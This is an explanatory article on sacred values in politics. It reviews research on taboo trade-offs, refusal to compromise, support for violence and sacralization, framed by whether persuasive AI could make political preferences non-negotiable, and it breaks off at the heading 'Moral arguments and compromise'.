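# Could persuasive AI turn negotiable political preferences into non-negotiable sacred values?

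## What is a sacred value, and how does it differ from a strong preference?

A sacred value is a position that a person treats as absolute and refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. Most political opinions are negotiable. People who want a higher minimum wage, for example, will usually settle for a smaller increase, or drop the demand if they get something else they want. Psychologists and anthropologists study sacred values because disputes over them are unusually hard to settle, and because people who hold them are more willing to endorse sacrifice and violence on their behalf. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence, which can now write political arguments and discuss them with millions of people, could turn ordinary opinions into sacred values on a large scale.

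Suppose two voters both want a minimum wage of $20 an hour. The first campaigns for it every weekend, but would accept $17 if the deal included a tax credit for low-paid workers. The second sees any wage below $20 as an assault on workers' dignity. He would refuse the deal even if it were ten times as generous, and the offer itself would offend him. Both would tick "strongly support" in an opinion poll, and the first may well work harder for the cause. They differ in whether they would accept a lower wage in exchange for something else.

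### Three definitions

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. They called exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. They predicted that people would be outraged at anyone who considered one, and that people who had only thought about one would feel tainted and try to reaffirm their loyalties. The reasoning is that some commitments consist partly in refusing to put a price on them, so someone who names a sum for which they would drop a friend is already not much of a friend.

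Economists and decision researchers encountered the same behavior when survey respondents would not say what a forest was worth. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) describes values that resist trade-offs, particularly with economic goods, and traces them to rules about what one may do rather than judgments about results. Such rules explain why people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one (Baron and Leshner, 2000, *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*), and that they should not buy stock in a company that fells forests even if their purchase would change nothing.

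The third definition comes from fieldwork in war zones and is the most practical. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) counts as sacred anything that people refuse to treat as exchangeable for material goods. Such a value need not be religious or old. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) points out that people can reason about a right to nuclear energy in the same way as about a holy site. *Religious and Sacred Imperatives in Human Conflict* (Atran and Ginges, 2012) argues that in a conflict "otherwise mundane sociopolitical preferences may become sacred values". This change is called sacralization, and the worry is that AI could cause it.

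### Having a price and having none

The difference is easy to write down. Let *m* be a person's money, or any other ordinary good, and let *u* measure how good an outcome is in that person's eyes. The price of a position is the smallest payment *p* for which

*u*(without the position, *m* + *p*) ≥ *u*(with the position, *m*)

For a preference, some finite *p* satisfies this, and a strong preference is one with a high price. For a sacred value, no *p* does. Baron and Leshner describe this in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution between one good and the other. One way to model this is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks outcomes the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter, with the second used only to break ties. The second voter ranks outcomes first by whether the wage is $20, and considers money only between outcomes that are equal on that point.

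Hardly anyone follows this rule strictly. Handfield (2019), in *The coevolution of sacred value and religion*, asks how much the owner of a sacred object would spend to make its desecration slightly less likely. At some point the owner would stop spending, which implies a price. Handfield therefore limits the claim of absoluteness to cases in which someone openly proposes the violation, and adds outrage at the proposal as a second defining feature. Tetlock and colleagues similarly concede that a sacred value is a preference people express, which their actual choices may contradict. Some people also profess absolute principles as a bargaining ploy.

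Even a sincerely professed absolute can soften under a simple challenge, though most did not in Baron and Leshner's 20-minute interviews. The interviewer read 50 students 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping trash in a river, and asked whether each was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. The students answered "never" 57% of the time. When then asked to think of benefits that would justify the act, they did so for about half of their "never" answers but withdrew only about 10% of those answers.

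*The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people would disavow their choices for real money. In the study, 43 adults chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, ranging from Coke versus Pepsi to belief in God. For each choice, they could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or decline to sell. Dice set the payment, so nobody gained by naming a false price. Most responses were either $1 or a refusal, with few in between. On average, people put 59% of their answers up for sale, and they sold more often than their earlier answers to hypothetical offers implied.

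The refusals are weaker evidence of pricelessness than they seem. Each participant's payout was an average over all the answers, sold and unsold, so one more sale could add at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that raising the $100 limit would have changed little, because bids became rarer as they approached it. But that pattern doesn't distinguish a person whose price is a million dollars from one who has no price. Other results from the study do suggest a difference in kind. In a follow-up survey, participants gave "right and wrong" as their reason for 73% of the answers they had refused to sell and for only 28% of the others. Brain scans also linked the unsold answers to regions that earlier research had tied to retrieving rules, and not to regions that weigh costs and benefits.

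### Moral conviction and identity fusion

Sacred values are often confused with moral conviction, which is the degree to which a person sees an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. Unlike attitudes that are merely strong, moral convictions are experienced as objectively true for everyone and are comparatively resistant to influence from authorities and peers, according to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021). Researchers therefore measure moral conviction separately from attitude strength. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025), participants rated how much their position on an issue reflected their core moral beliefs, and separately rated how important it was to them and how certain they were.

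A person can have a strong moral conviction and still make deals. Someone may think poverty wages are wrong and still accept half the raise they wanted, because half is better for the workers than nothing. In practice, though, people with strong moral convictions do tend to resist compromise. Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, recounts an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Ryan on Social Security, the US public pension program. People with more moralized views were more resistant to compromise, and few of those with strong convictions would take extra money if it meant a donation to a lobby group on the other side. Sloman suspects that sacred values produce the effects that psychologists attribute to moral conviction, but Ryan's experiment doesn't settle whether he is right.

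Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, or sometimes with a cause, so strong that defending it feels like defending oneself. It includes no refusal to trade and no explicit moral judgment. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) measured sacred values, moral conviction and identity fusion in six studies on gun rights and abortion. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, sacred values correlated with moral conviction at 0.53 to 0.72 and with fusion at 0.26 to 0.66. In five studies, the survey items formed three separate clusters. In the sixth, with Spanish participants, the items on sacred values and moral conviction formed a single cluster, so those two are less clearly distinct from each other than from fusion.

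The questions themselves show what each measure can detect:

| Measure | Typical question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred value, as a category (Sheikh and colleagues 2013) | In extreme circumstances, would it be permissible to compromise on this? | Five options; only refusal "no matter how great the benefits or losses" counts as sacred |
| Sacred value, by price (Berns and colleagues) | Is there a dollar amount you would accept to disavow this? | Yes or no |
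| Sacred value, as a scale (Martel and colleagues) | "My position on gun control is non-negotiable" | 1 to 7 |
| Moral conviction (*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*) | Is your position "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong?" | 1 to 5 |
| Identity fusion (Martel and colleagues) | "I am one with my position on gun control" | 1 to 7 |
| Willingness to fight and die (Martel and colleagues) | "I would fight someone threatening my position on gun control" | 1 to 7 |

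Researchers try to predict the outcome in the last row from the other rows. Sheikh and colleagues (2016) used a harsher version, which asked Muslim participants whether they would lose their job, go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment or die to defend sharia law. All of these items record what people say they would do, not their actual behavior.

### Why a higher average is not enough

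Suppose 1,000 people rate their moral conviction about the minimum wage from 1 to 5, and a message raises the average from 3.0 to 3.3. This could happen because 300 people moved from 2 to 3 ("slightly" to "moderately"), or because 75 people moved from 1 to 5. In neither case does the average show whether anyone now refuses every compromise, because people weren't asked about compromise. Baron and Leshner raise this objection to older surveys in which people rated principles from unimportant to extremely important, since such ratings don't clearly show what a person would give up. The scale in the table's third row does measure whether people see a value as non-negotiable, but its average has the same defect, because it can rise when people move from 3 to 4 and still don't agree strongly.

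The relevant measure is the share of people who pick the absolute answer, and it can stay the same while other measures change. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran reminded some of 1,200 Palestinians of their own side's support for a demand, or of Israeli opposition to it. The reminders affected how people ranked the demand's importance but had no detectable effect on the share who held it sacred, which was already around 80% and had little room to rise. Ordinary polling can also miss a rise in absolutism. Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta in which absolutist rhetoric did not change students' opinions but made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for normal democratic politics.

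### How researchers report AI persuasion

The AI systems in question are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. An LLM can write an argument for either side of an issue in seconds and, in conversation, answer a person's particular objections.

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to an AI message or a control group, then ask everyone how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 55 and the other group 60, the effect is 5 percentage points. Many people may have shifted slightly, so this does not mean that 5% changed sides.

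The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people normally differ from one another. Dividing the difference between two groups by the SD makes results comparable across different scales. In one of the experiments by Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), people who first answered questions about their religious practice claimed 15.85 sacred values on average, compared with 13.50 for people who answered those questions afterward. The SD was about 4.5, so the effect was 2.35 / 4.5, or roughly 0.5 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large. The 0.5 SD estimate is rough because the experiment had only 56 participants.

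We need a further assumption to infer anything about sacred values from an effect measured in standard deviations (SDs). Suppose commitment to an issue follows a bell curve, people above a fixed cut-off refuse all trades, and 10% of the population starts above it. A message that moves everyone up by 0.1 SD would raise that share to about 12%, and a shift of 0.5 SD would raise it to about 22%. But if refusing to trade is a different way of thinking rather than the far end of a scale, as the results of Berns and colleagues suggest, the same shift in the average might leave the share at 10%.

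### What would have to be true

The worry that AI could make political positions non-negotiable on a large scale is justified only if five claims are all true.

1. AI messages or conversations moralize an issue, meaning that they raise people's moral conviction about it.
2. The change goes far enough that people who would have accepted some trade now refuse all of them. *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, a study of short AI-written moral arguments, bears on this claim most directly.
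3. The change lasts. When Berns and colleagues went back to their participants 6 to 14 months later, people chose the same side again on 96% of the answers they had refused to sell. A "never" that fades within a week is not the same thing.
4. It reaches many people in ordinary use, and not only paid volunteers who read whatever an experimenter shows them.
5. It alters how people bargain, or whether they support or commit violence, and not just how they fill in a survey.

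The fourth and fifth claims depend on each other. A rare effect could matter for violence if it were strong, because a handful of people is enough to carry out an attack. An effect would have to be more widespread to obstruct democratic bargaining, because politicians can usually ignore a few voters who reject every compromise on the minimum wage, but not a few million.

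## What happens to compromise and support for violence when an issue becomes sacred?

When one side of a dispute comes to treat its demand as sacred, it can reject deals that both sides would previously have accepted. Suppose minimum wage campaigners ask for $20 an hour but would settle for $16, and employers would accept up to $18. Both sides would then prefer any wage between $16 and $18 to continuing the fight, a range negotiators call the zone of possible agreement.

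Suppose next that the campaigners harden and insist on at least $19. The two ranges no longer overlap, but money can still close the gap. Say that each extra dollar on the wage costs employers $3 billion a year, and that campaigners want $2 billion a year for low-paid workers for every dollar by which the wage falls short of $19. If employers pay *T* billion dollars a year on top of a wage of *w*, both sides accept when

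2 × (19 − *w*) ≤ *T* ≤ 3 × (18 − *w*)

At a wage of $15, the campaigners need at least $8 billion and employers will pay up to $9 billion, so a payment of $8.5 billion satisfies both.

If the campaigners instead come to see $20 as sacred, no payment makes up for a lower wage, so raising *T* cannot restore any deal below $20, including the one at $15. An agreement is then possible only if employers accept $20, which they would still do for $6 billion a year in compensation. A side that is alone in refusing to trade may therefore get everything it wants, which gives people a reason to fake such a refusal. But if employers also come to see any wage above $18 as an intolerable attack on their freedom, no agreement is possible.

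Real disputes involve several issues at once, which usually makes deals easier to find. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, looked for deals that both Israelis and Palestinians would prefer to the status quo. In 2022, they asked 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians to rank possible peace agreements made up of eight components, such as land swaps, prisoner releases and water rights. They calculated that, on average, both populations would prefer 55 of the 256 possible combinations to the status quo. The calculation assumes that people will accept a loss on one component for a gain on another. People who hold one component sacred won't make that exchange, and the averages don't show how many of them there are.

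International relations scholars have a similar puzzle about war. Fighting is so costly that there should usually be some settlement both sides prefer. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reviews the standard explanations for why they fight anyway, such as uncertainty about the enemy's strength, doubts that it will keep its promises, and issues that cannot be divided. Atran argues that a holy city or a claim to sovereignty can be "effectively indivisible" because of how people feel about it, even where the land itself would be easy to divide.

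### Peace deals with money and with apologies

In the wage example, a payment to people with a sacred value simply fails. The best-known test of these ideas comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where Ginges, Atran and colleagues found that a payment can also make matters worse (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007).

The survey participants were 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all living in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises, but only some refused them absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% ruled out ceding any of the "Land of Israel", whatever the Jewish people might gain in return. Among the students, 54% held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return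 sacred, and around 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third read a bare deal, in which their side made a painful concession in exchange for peace. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest read it with a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something sacred to it. Each population took part in two experiments, and these are the deals from one of each pair:

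| Participants | Concession in every version | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
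| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The US and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions to have no material effect. For example, the deal presented to settlers already stated that Israel would not absorb any refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would not have changed where anyone lived.

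Adding material benefits to the deal made settlers and students without a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violent opposition to it, as an economist would expect. Settlers and students who held the issue sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence, as did refugees with a sacred value.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. Among the settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell by three-quarters compared with the bare deal. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack fell by about half. (If 40% had felt joy after reading the bare deal, this drop would leave about 26%.) Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust also fell by about half, but the paper reports no corresponding drop in their support for violence. The concessions didn't make participants more confident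 that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have worked for some other reason.

Ginges and colleagues quote interviews in which political leaders made similar demands. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, said in 2006, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948, and then we can talk". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to first recognize Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man demanded a concession that would cost almost no money before bargaining over things that cost a great deal.

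The researchers assigned the deals at random, so we can be fairly confident that the added money or apology caused the change in reactions. But they could not assign sacred values at random. Settlers who refused to give up any land may have differed from other settlers in other ways, such as how religious they were or how much they distrusted Palestinians, and those differences could explain why they reacted badly to the added money. The study therefore doesn't establish that a person who newly came to see the land as sacred would start to react as these settlers did.

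The other limitation is the measure of violence. Settlers and refugees predicted how far their own community would support violent opposition. People often assume that others share their feelings, but a settler could expect his neighbors to support violence without supporting it himself.

### Do absolute refusals give way when the stakes rise?

Some researchers suspect that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people abandon them once keeping them becomes burdensome enough or giving them up becomes rewarding enough. Ginges and colleagues trace this objection to laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students and unrealistic scenarios, in which participants quite easily modified supposedly absolute commitments. Describing a trade differently can also make people more willing to accept it. According to Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, people are more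 willing to sell their organs for transplants when told that this is the only way to prevent deaths. They can then see the sale as a choice between two sacred values, the body and a life, rather than as an exchange of the body for cash.

The evidence on how often people abandon absolute positions is mixed. Students in Baron and Leshner's study withdrew only about a tenth of their "never" answers under questioning, fewer than the objection implies, but they were not offered money to change their answers.

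The peace-deal experiments partly address the objection, since the issues were real and central to the participants' lives. If participants had refused because of strong but ordinary preferences, a better offer should have reduced opposition at least a little. Instead, it increased opposition. Insultingly low offers don't fully explain this result. A family might consider giving up East Jerusalem for some sum and still take offense at $1,000 a year, but in two of the six experiments the added benefit was substantial, a life of peace and prosperity free of violence from the other side. Settlers who held the issue sacred reacted badly to that offer too.

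The experiments can't rule out posturing. All the deals were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by getting angry, and those who hoped for better terms had a reason to sound immovable. I think the most defensible reading is that sacred values change how people react to an offer, at least at first, and that we don't know how many of these values would survive a real offer that was large, lasting and tactfully described. For politics, the first reaction may matter more, because a leader who expects outrage at a proposal may never make it.

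### Tougher bargaining without a sacred value

People are also less willing to compromise on issues they see in strongly moral terms, even if they would accept some trades. In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) measured people's moral conviction and then asked them about political deals. The first study covered 1,610 people and five issues, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*. Those who saw an issue in moral terms were less willing to compromise on it, whether or not their position was extreme.

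In the second study, 1,345 Americans answered questions about Social Security, which most people consider an economic issue. Participants compared two candidates for Congress who shared their view, one of whom described part of the program as negotiable. After Ryan accounted for other aspects of participants' attitudes, relative support for the flexible candidate was lower among people with the highest moral conviction than among those with the lowest, by about 11% of the scale's range. The corresponding gap between people with the most and least extreme positions was 13%. How much the issue affected people personally made no detectable difference.

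Ryan offered these same people money that came with a donation to their opponents. At most, they could take $4 while the opposing group got $5. When the group was the conservative Tea Party Patriots, 65% turned down any payment, and when it was a progressive organization, 44% did. Moral conviction predicted refusal, though the link was only at the edge of statistical significance. Turning down $4 also doesn't show that no amount would be enough, because someone weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way could decide to give up $4 to keep $5 from a group they dislike.

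Three experiments in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2019) found a similar pattern when people bargained over political policies with real payoffs at stake. Moral conviction and extremity each predicted tougher strategies independently of the other. Personal relevance again had no effect, and the results for importance were inconsistent.

Ryan compared each person's answers across five issues, in samples of students and online workers, and found that the same person was less favorable to compromise on the issues they moralized more. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* argues that absolutism is partly a psychological predisposition and not only a feature of particular issues, but a general rigidity can't explain this difference within one person. Something else about the more moralized issues may have produced both the moral conviction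 and the resistance to compromise.

These findings suggest that an AI message that raised moral conviction could make deals harder to reach even if it never produced a sacred value. They also suggest that this harm would be smaller than the harm from creating a sacred value, because tough bargainers can still reach agreements that absolutists often can't.

### Willingness to fight and die

The most striking numbers on violence come from *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (Hamid, Pretus and colleagues, 2019), a brain-imaging study of 30 men in Barcelona. The researchers surveyed 146 men from the city's Pakistani community to find those who endorsed violent jihad, approved of violence against civilians and said they would personally advocate or use violence. Of the 45 who met these criteria, 30 agreed to a brain scan. All supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai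 attacks and an associate of Al Qaeda.

In the scanner, the men rated their willingness to fight and die for various causes from 1 to 7. They averaged 6.61 for values they held sacred and 3.8 for other values. When the value was sacred, they also answered faster and showed less activity in brain regions that earlier research had linked to calculating downsides and consequences. This fits the idea that people don't weigh up a sacred value each time it comes up, though it could also mean that the men had settled these questions long ago and found them easy.

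Part of the gap in the ratings probably reflects importance rather than sacredness, because the researchers compared the six sacred values each man ranked as most important with six non-sacred values picked at random. They also selected men who already endorsed violence, so the score of 6.61 is weak evidence about people with sacred values in general. For example, a voter who will never accept a wage below $20 would probably not be willing to die over it.

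Six months later, Hamid and colleagues reached 18 of the men and found that they classified almost all the values as they had before. This is good evidence that established sacred values last, at least among committed militants, but we can't infer from it whether a value someone acquired last week from a conversation would last as well.

The men's willingness to fight was easier to change. After the first ratings, the researchers showed them invented average ratings for "the Pakistani community in Barcelona". When the supposed average was two points below a man's own rating, he tended to lower his. The shift was about as large for sacred values as for others, although with 30 participants the study could have missed a modest difference. The men were more outraged by the community's supposed answers when the value was sacred, but they still moved their ratings toward them. Hamid and colleagues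 conclude that peers might reduce people's commitment to violence without persuading them to give up the value.

The study could not properly test whether peers can also increase willingness to fight, because most ratings for sacred values were already near 7. It also did not check whether the reductions lasted beyond the session.

Identity fusion, the feeling of oneness with a group or cause, may explain willingness to fight and die better than sacred values do. In all six of their studies on gun rights and abortion, Martel and colleagues found that fusion was the strongest predictor when considered alongside sacred values and moral conviction. In the first study, each extra point on the seven-point fusion scale was associated with 0.18 points more willingness, compared with 0.08 points for sacred values. Moral conviction added no detectable predictive power. Together, the three measures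 explained only about a fifth of the differences in willingness between people.

The dispute matters because a message could plausibly make an issue sacred without producing fusion. An argument that a wage below $20 violates human dignity might persuade someone never to accept less, but it gives them no particular reason to feel at one with other campaigners. If fusion is the main cause of support for violence, AI that sacralized an issue would threaten compromise more than peace. Atran thinks the most dedicated fighters combine fusion with sacred values. Martel and colleagues found no sign that the combination had an effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects, but they studied ordinary Americans and Spaniards, few of whom have ever had to fight.

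### From survey answers to actual violence

Surveys can easily exaggerate support for violence. If 100 of 1,000 respondents don't read the questions and pick one of four answers at random, two of which count as support for violence, about 50 of them will count as supporters by accident. If 2% of the other 900 really support violence, that adds only 18 people, but the measured figure will be nearly 7%. Vague questions can also inflate the figure. Someone who agrees that they "would fight someone threatening my position on gun control" may have a heated argument in mind.

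Such errors are a bigger problem for correlations than for experimental results. A person who ticks the highest box on every question will seem to have both a sacred value and a wish to die for it. Martel and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks, which reduces this problem but doesn't fix vague wording. In the experiments by Ginges and colleagues, random answers would be equally common among people who read each version of a peace deal, so they would make differences harder to detect but can't explain why money increased support for violence.

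Research on protests comes closer to measuring behavior. In *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) describe moralization as a risk factor for violence that is not always sufficient to cause it. They studied the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody. Moral language on Twitter increased on days with violent protests, and its hourly frequency predicted later arrests, according to the preprint, *When protests turn violent*.

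That doesn't mean the tweets caused the violence, since news of a confrontation could have set off both. The number of arrests also depends on what the police do as well as on what protesters do. The measure of moral language was very broad, and it included tweets that show little sign of absolutism. For example, a tweet reproduced by USC Today that offered prayers to the police and their families counted as moral because it expressed care and purity.

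The researchers then ran experiments, each with more than 200 people, in which participants read about the 2017 clashes in Charlottesville, Virginia, and judged the use of violence against far-right protesters. USC Dornsife's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent* reports that people were more willing to consider violence the more certain they were that many others shared their views. This agrees with the Barcelona study, where the supposed opinion of the community changed how far men said they would go. It also suggests that an AI system that told users all decent people agreed with them could be more dangerous than one that only supplied moral arguments. But these experiments, too, measured only what people said about violence, not what they did.

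The evidence from people who have fought is more limited. Atran reports that his research group found fighters for the Islamic State and for the Kurdish PKK more likely than regular soldiers in Iraq to be committed regardless of the risks. He cites both casualty rates and psychological measures. Casualty rates reflect behavior, but they describe whole groups, which also differ in training, tactics and how harshly they punish desertion.

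People's attitudes can affect a conflict even if they never fight, because they can vote. In the 2006 Palestinian legislative elections, Hamas won 44% of the popular vote against 41% for its secular rival Fatah, and that narrow lead gave it 57% of the seats. Ginges and colleagues attribute the result largely to religious voters who strongly opposed the peace process.

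## What turns an ordinary political preference into a sacred value?

Most of the people in these conflict studies already held their sacred values before researchers studied them, so we know much more about how they react to offers than about how they came to refuse them. To observe a preference becoming sacred, a researcher would have to ask people whether they would trade it, expose a random half of them to a possible cause, and then ask everyone again. One small experiment in Barcelona did all of this. Other researchers have compared people who hold a sacred value with people who don't, or have measured a milder change, usually a rise in moral conviction.

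### Ritual and threats to the group

Gandhi turned salt into a sacred value in the campaign against British colonial rule. Sheikh and colleagues use this example in their 2012 paper on religion and group threat. They explain such changes with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that ritual sets ordinary things apart from the rest of life. Water that people use in a ceremony becomes holy water, and they stop treating it like other water. A group in conflict with its neighbors may also perform rituals more often and bring the disputed land or right into them. For example, a congregation that prays every week for the return of a lost city may stop thinking of the city as something its leaders could trade.

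The evidence for this theory is suggestive at best. In the first of three studies, 334 Americans chose between opposing statements and said whether any sum of money would make them switch. More frequent prayer and attendance at services went with more refusals to switch, but the correlation was only 0.10, so religious practice accounted for about 1% of the variation in refusals. The link was about as strong for statements with no religious content, such as those on gun ownership.

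In the second study, the small experiment on question order, answering questions about religious practice first added about two sacred values out of a possible 20. This is relevant here because only a few lines of text differed. However, the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores effects in the unexpected direction. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

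The details also fit the theory poorly. The questions had their largest effect on people who scored zero for religiosity, adding about five sacred values, and had little or no effect on more religious people. Sheikh and colleagues attribute this difference to a ceiling on the number of sacred values people could report. But it's still odd that a reminder of ritual would work so well on people who don't take part in any. Perhaps questions about religion just put people in a solemn mood.

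The third study followed 600 young Palestinians from 2006 to 2011. In the first three surveys, they reported how often they prayed and went to a mosque, and how far they agreed that Palestinians "must always be fearful of danger". In the last survey, more than 80% ruled out each of three concessions, whatever the benefits. On two of the issues, sovereignty over East Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, frequent worship was associated with holding a sacred value mainly among those who perceived a lot of danger. The paper's regression implies that about 96% of frequent worshippers who perceived high danger held East Jerusalem sacred, compared with 84% to 88% for the other combinations of high or low worship and perceived danger.

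Nearly everyone held the values sacred, so it is hard to detect any cause from these figures. The analysis also uses only the 2011 answers about concessions, so we can't tell whether anyone's position had changed since 2006.

### A recent sacred value in Iran

Religious attachment to Jerusalem is ancient, but Iran's nuclear program is recent enough that any sacred value attached to it must have formed within a few decades. In a small survey reported in *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), some Iranians treated the program as sacred, though it was unclear whether they meant nuclear energy or nuclear weapons.

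Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, ran separate online experiments on nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, with 1,997 Iranians in total. Among those asked about energy, 14% said that Iran should not stop its program however great the benefits, as did 13% of those asked about weapons. Participants then read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their programs. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others added a threat of sanctions. People who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less when it came with money or a threat, and they expected it to make other Iranians angrier. In the weapons experiment, these additions had no detectable effect.

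Official rhetoric may be one cause. Iran's leaders called the nuclear program an "inalienable" right, and the economics minister compared the sanctions to those that non-Muslim Arabs had imposed on the Prophet Muhammad. But this rhetoric was only about energy, and many religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. That might explain why offering money backfired in the experiment on energy but not in the one on weapons. About 15% of participants living in Iran held a sacred value on the nuclear issue, compared with 10% of those abroad. Within Iran, the share was 18% in more rural provinces and 13% in urban areas such as Tehran. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that people in areas with little access to Western media may have heard more of the government's message.

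I don't think this establishes that the speeches created the sacred value. People who feel close to the regime hear more of its speeches, but they also have other reasons to adopt its positions. If years of rhetoric about energy had made energy sacred, we would expect more people to hold energy sacred than weapons, but the two shares were almost equal. The contrast in how people reacted to money is also uncertain. The weapons experiment included only 75 people with a sacred value, and a direct test of whether the pattern differed between energy and weapons did not reach statistical significance.

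### Two minutes of rejection

In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) tested whether social exclusion makes people more absolute about their values. They surveyed 535 mostly young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona, then scanned the brains of 38 who had expressed willingness to use or assist violence for values that jihadist groups advocate. Before the scan, each man considered a list of values, such as the veiling of women in public and the Palestinian right of return. The researchers classed a value as sacred if he would not give it up for benefits such as better economic conditions for his community.

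Each man then played a two-minute online game of catch with three supposed players called Dani, Jose and Javi. Men in one group received the ball only twice in 30 throws, while men in the other received it a third of the time. The excluded men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not held sacred, but their ratings for sacred values showed no similar rise. Activity in a brain region that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules also became more alike for the two kinds of value. Pretus and colleagues describe this as a partial "sacralization effect".

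That label is stronger than the most direct measure supports. After the scan, the researchers offered the men the same trades again for the six values they had not held sacred. On average, 1.54 of the six now met the test for a sacred value among the excluded men, and 1.25 among the others. That difference could easily be chance, but only 27 men answered, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The results do suggest that someone can become more willing to fight for a position without becoming less willing to trade it.

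Nobody had rejected the men in the comparison group, yet after the game they refused to trade about a fifth of the values they would have traded before it. Either people answer such questions somewhat inconsistently, or having just rated their willingness to fight and die a hundred times made every value seem more important to the men. A study with no comparison group would have reported this change as sacralization.

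### Moral arguments and practical ones

None of the studies so far involved an argument. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) ran the most informative experiments on arguments, reported in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. They recruited American adults online and tried to turn them against a new technology. The technology was police-style crime surveillance in the first experiment, with 2,151 people, and hiring algorithms in the other two, with 1,590 and 1,015.

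All participants read a neutral description of the technology, and a control group read nothing more. The other groups also read about its disadvantages, along with a factual example. Some read moral arguments that the technology was harmful or unfair or, in one version, that it violated people's liberty. Others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient. In the first two experiments, participants had stated their views a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change. Everyone answered the final questions straight after reading.

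The table shows each message's effect relative to the control group, in standard deviations. The first experiment had two moral messages, and the table lists the one about harm before the one about liberty.

| Experiment | Support for the technology: moral message | Support: practical message | Moral conviction: moral message | Moral conviction: practical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crime surveillance | −0.44, −0.42 | −0.43 | +0.24, +0.16 | −0.10 |
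| 2. Hiring algorithm | −0.44 | −0.46 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring algorithm | −0.78 | −0.67 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

The two kinds of message were about equally persuasive but had opposite effects on moral conviction, although the −0.10 in the first experiment was not quite statistically significant, unlike the two later results. If the same held for the minimum wage, "low pay is an insult to human dignity" and "higher pay reduces staff turnover" would persuade similar numbers of people, but the first argument would make them more inclined to see the question as one of right and wrong, and the second less.

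Marietta's 2008 experiment compared absolutist arguments only with pragmatic ones. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that the study was too small and, without a control group, could not show whether the absolutist arguments raised people's conviction or the pragmatic ones lowered it. Their own results suggest that both happen. On average, the moral messages raised conviction by more than the practical messages lowered it.

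The third experiment produced the largest effects, but I would put less weight on their size. Participants in the other experiments, unlike those in the third, had stated an opinion a week earlier, and doing so might have made them more reluctant to change their answers.

### Moral arguments and compromise

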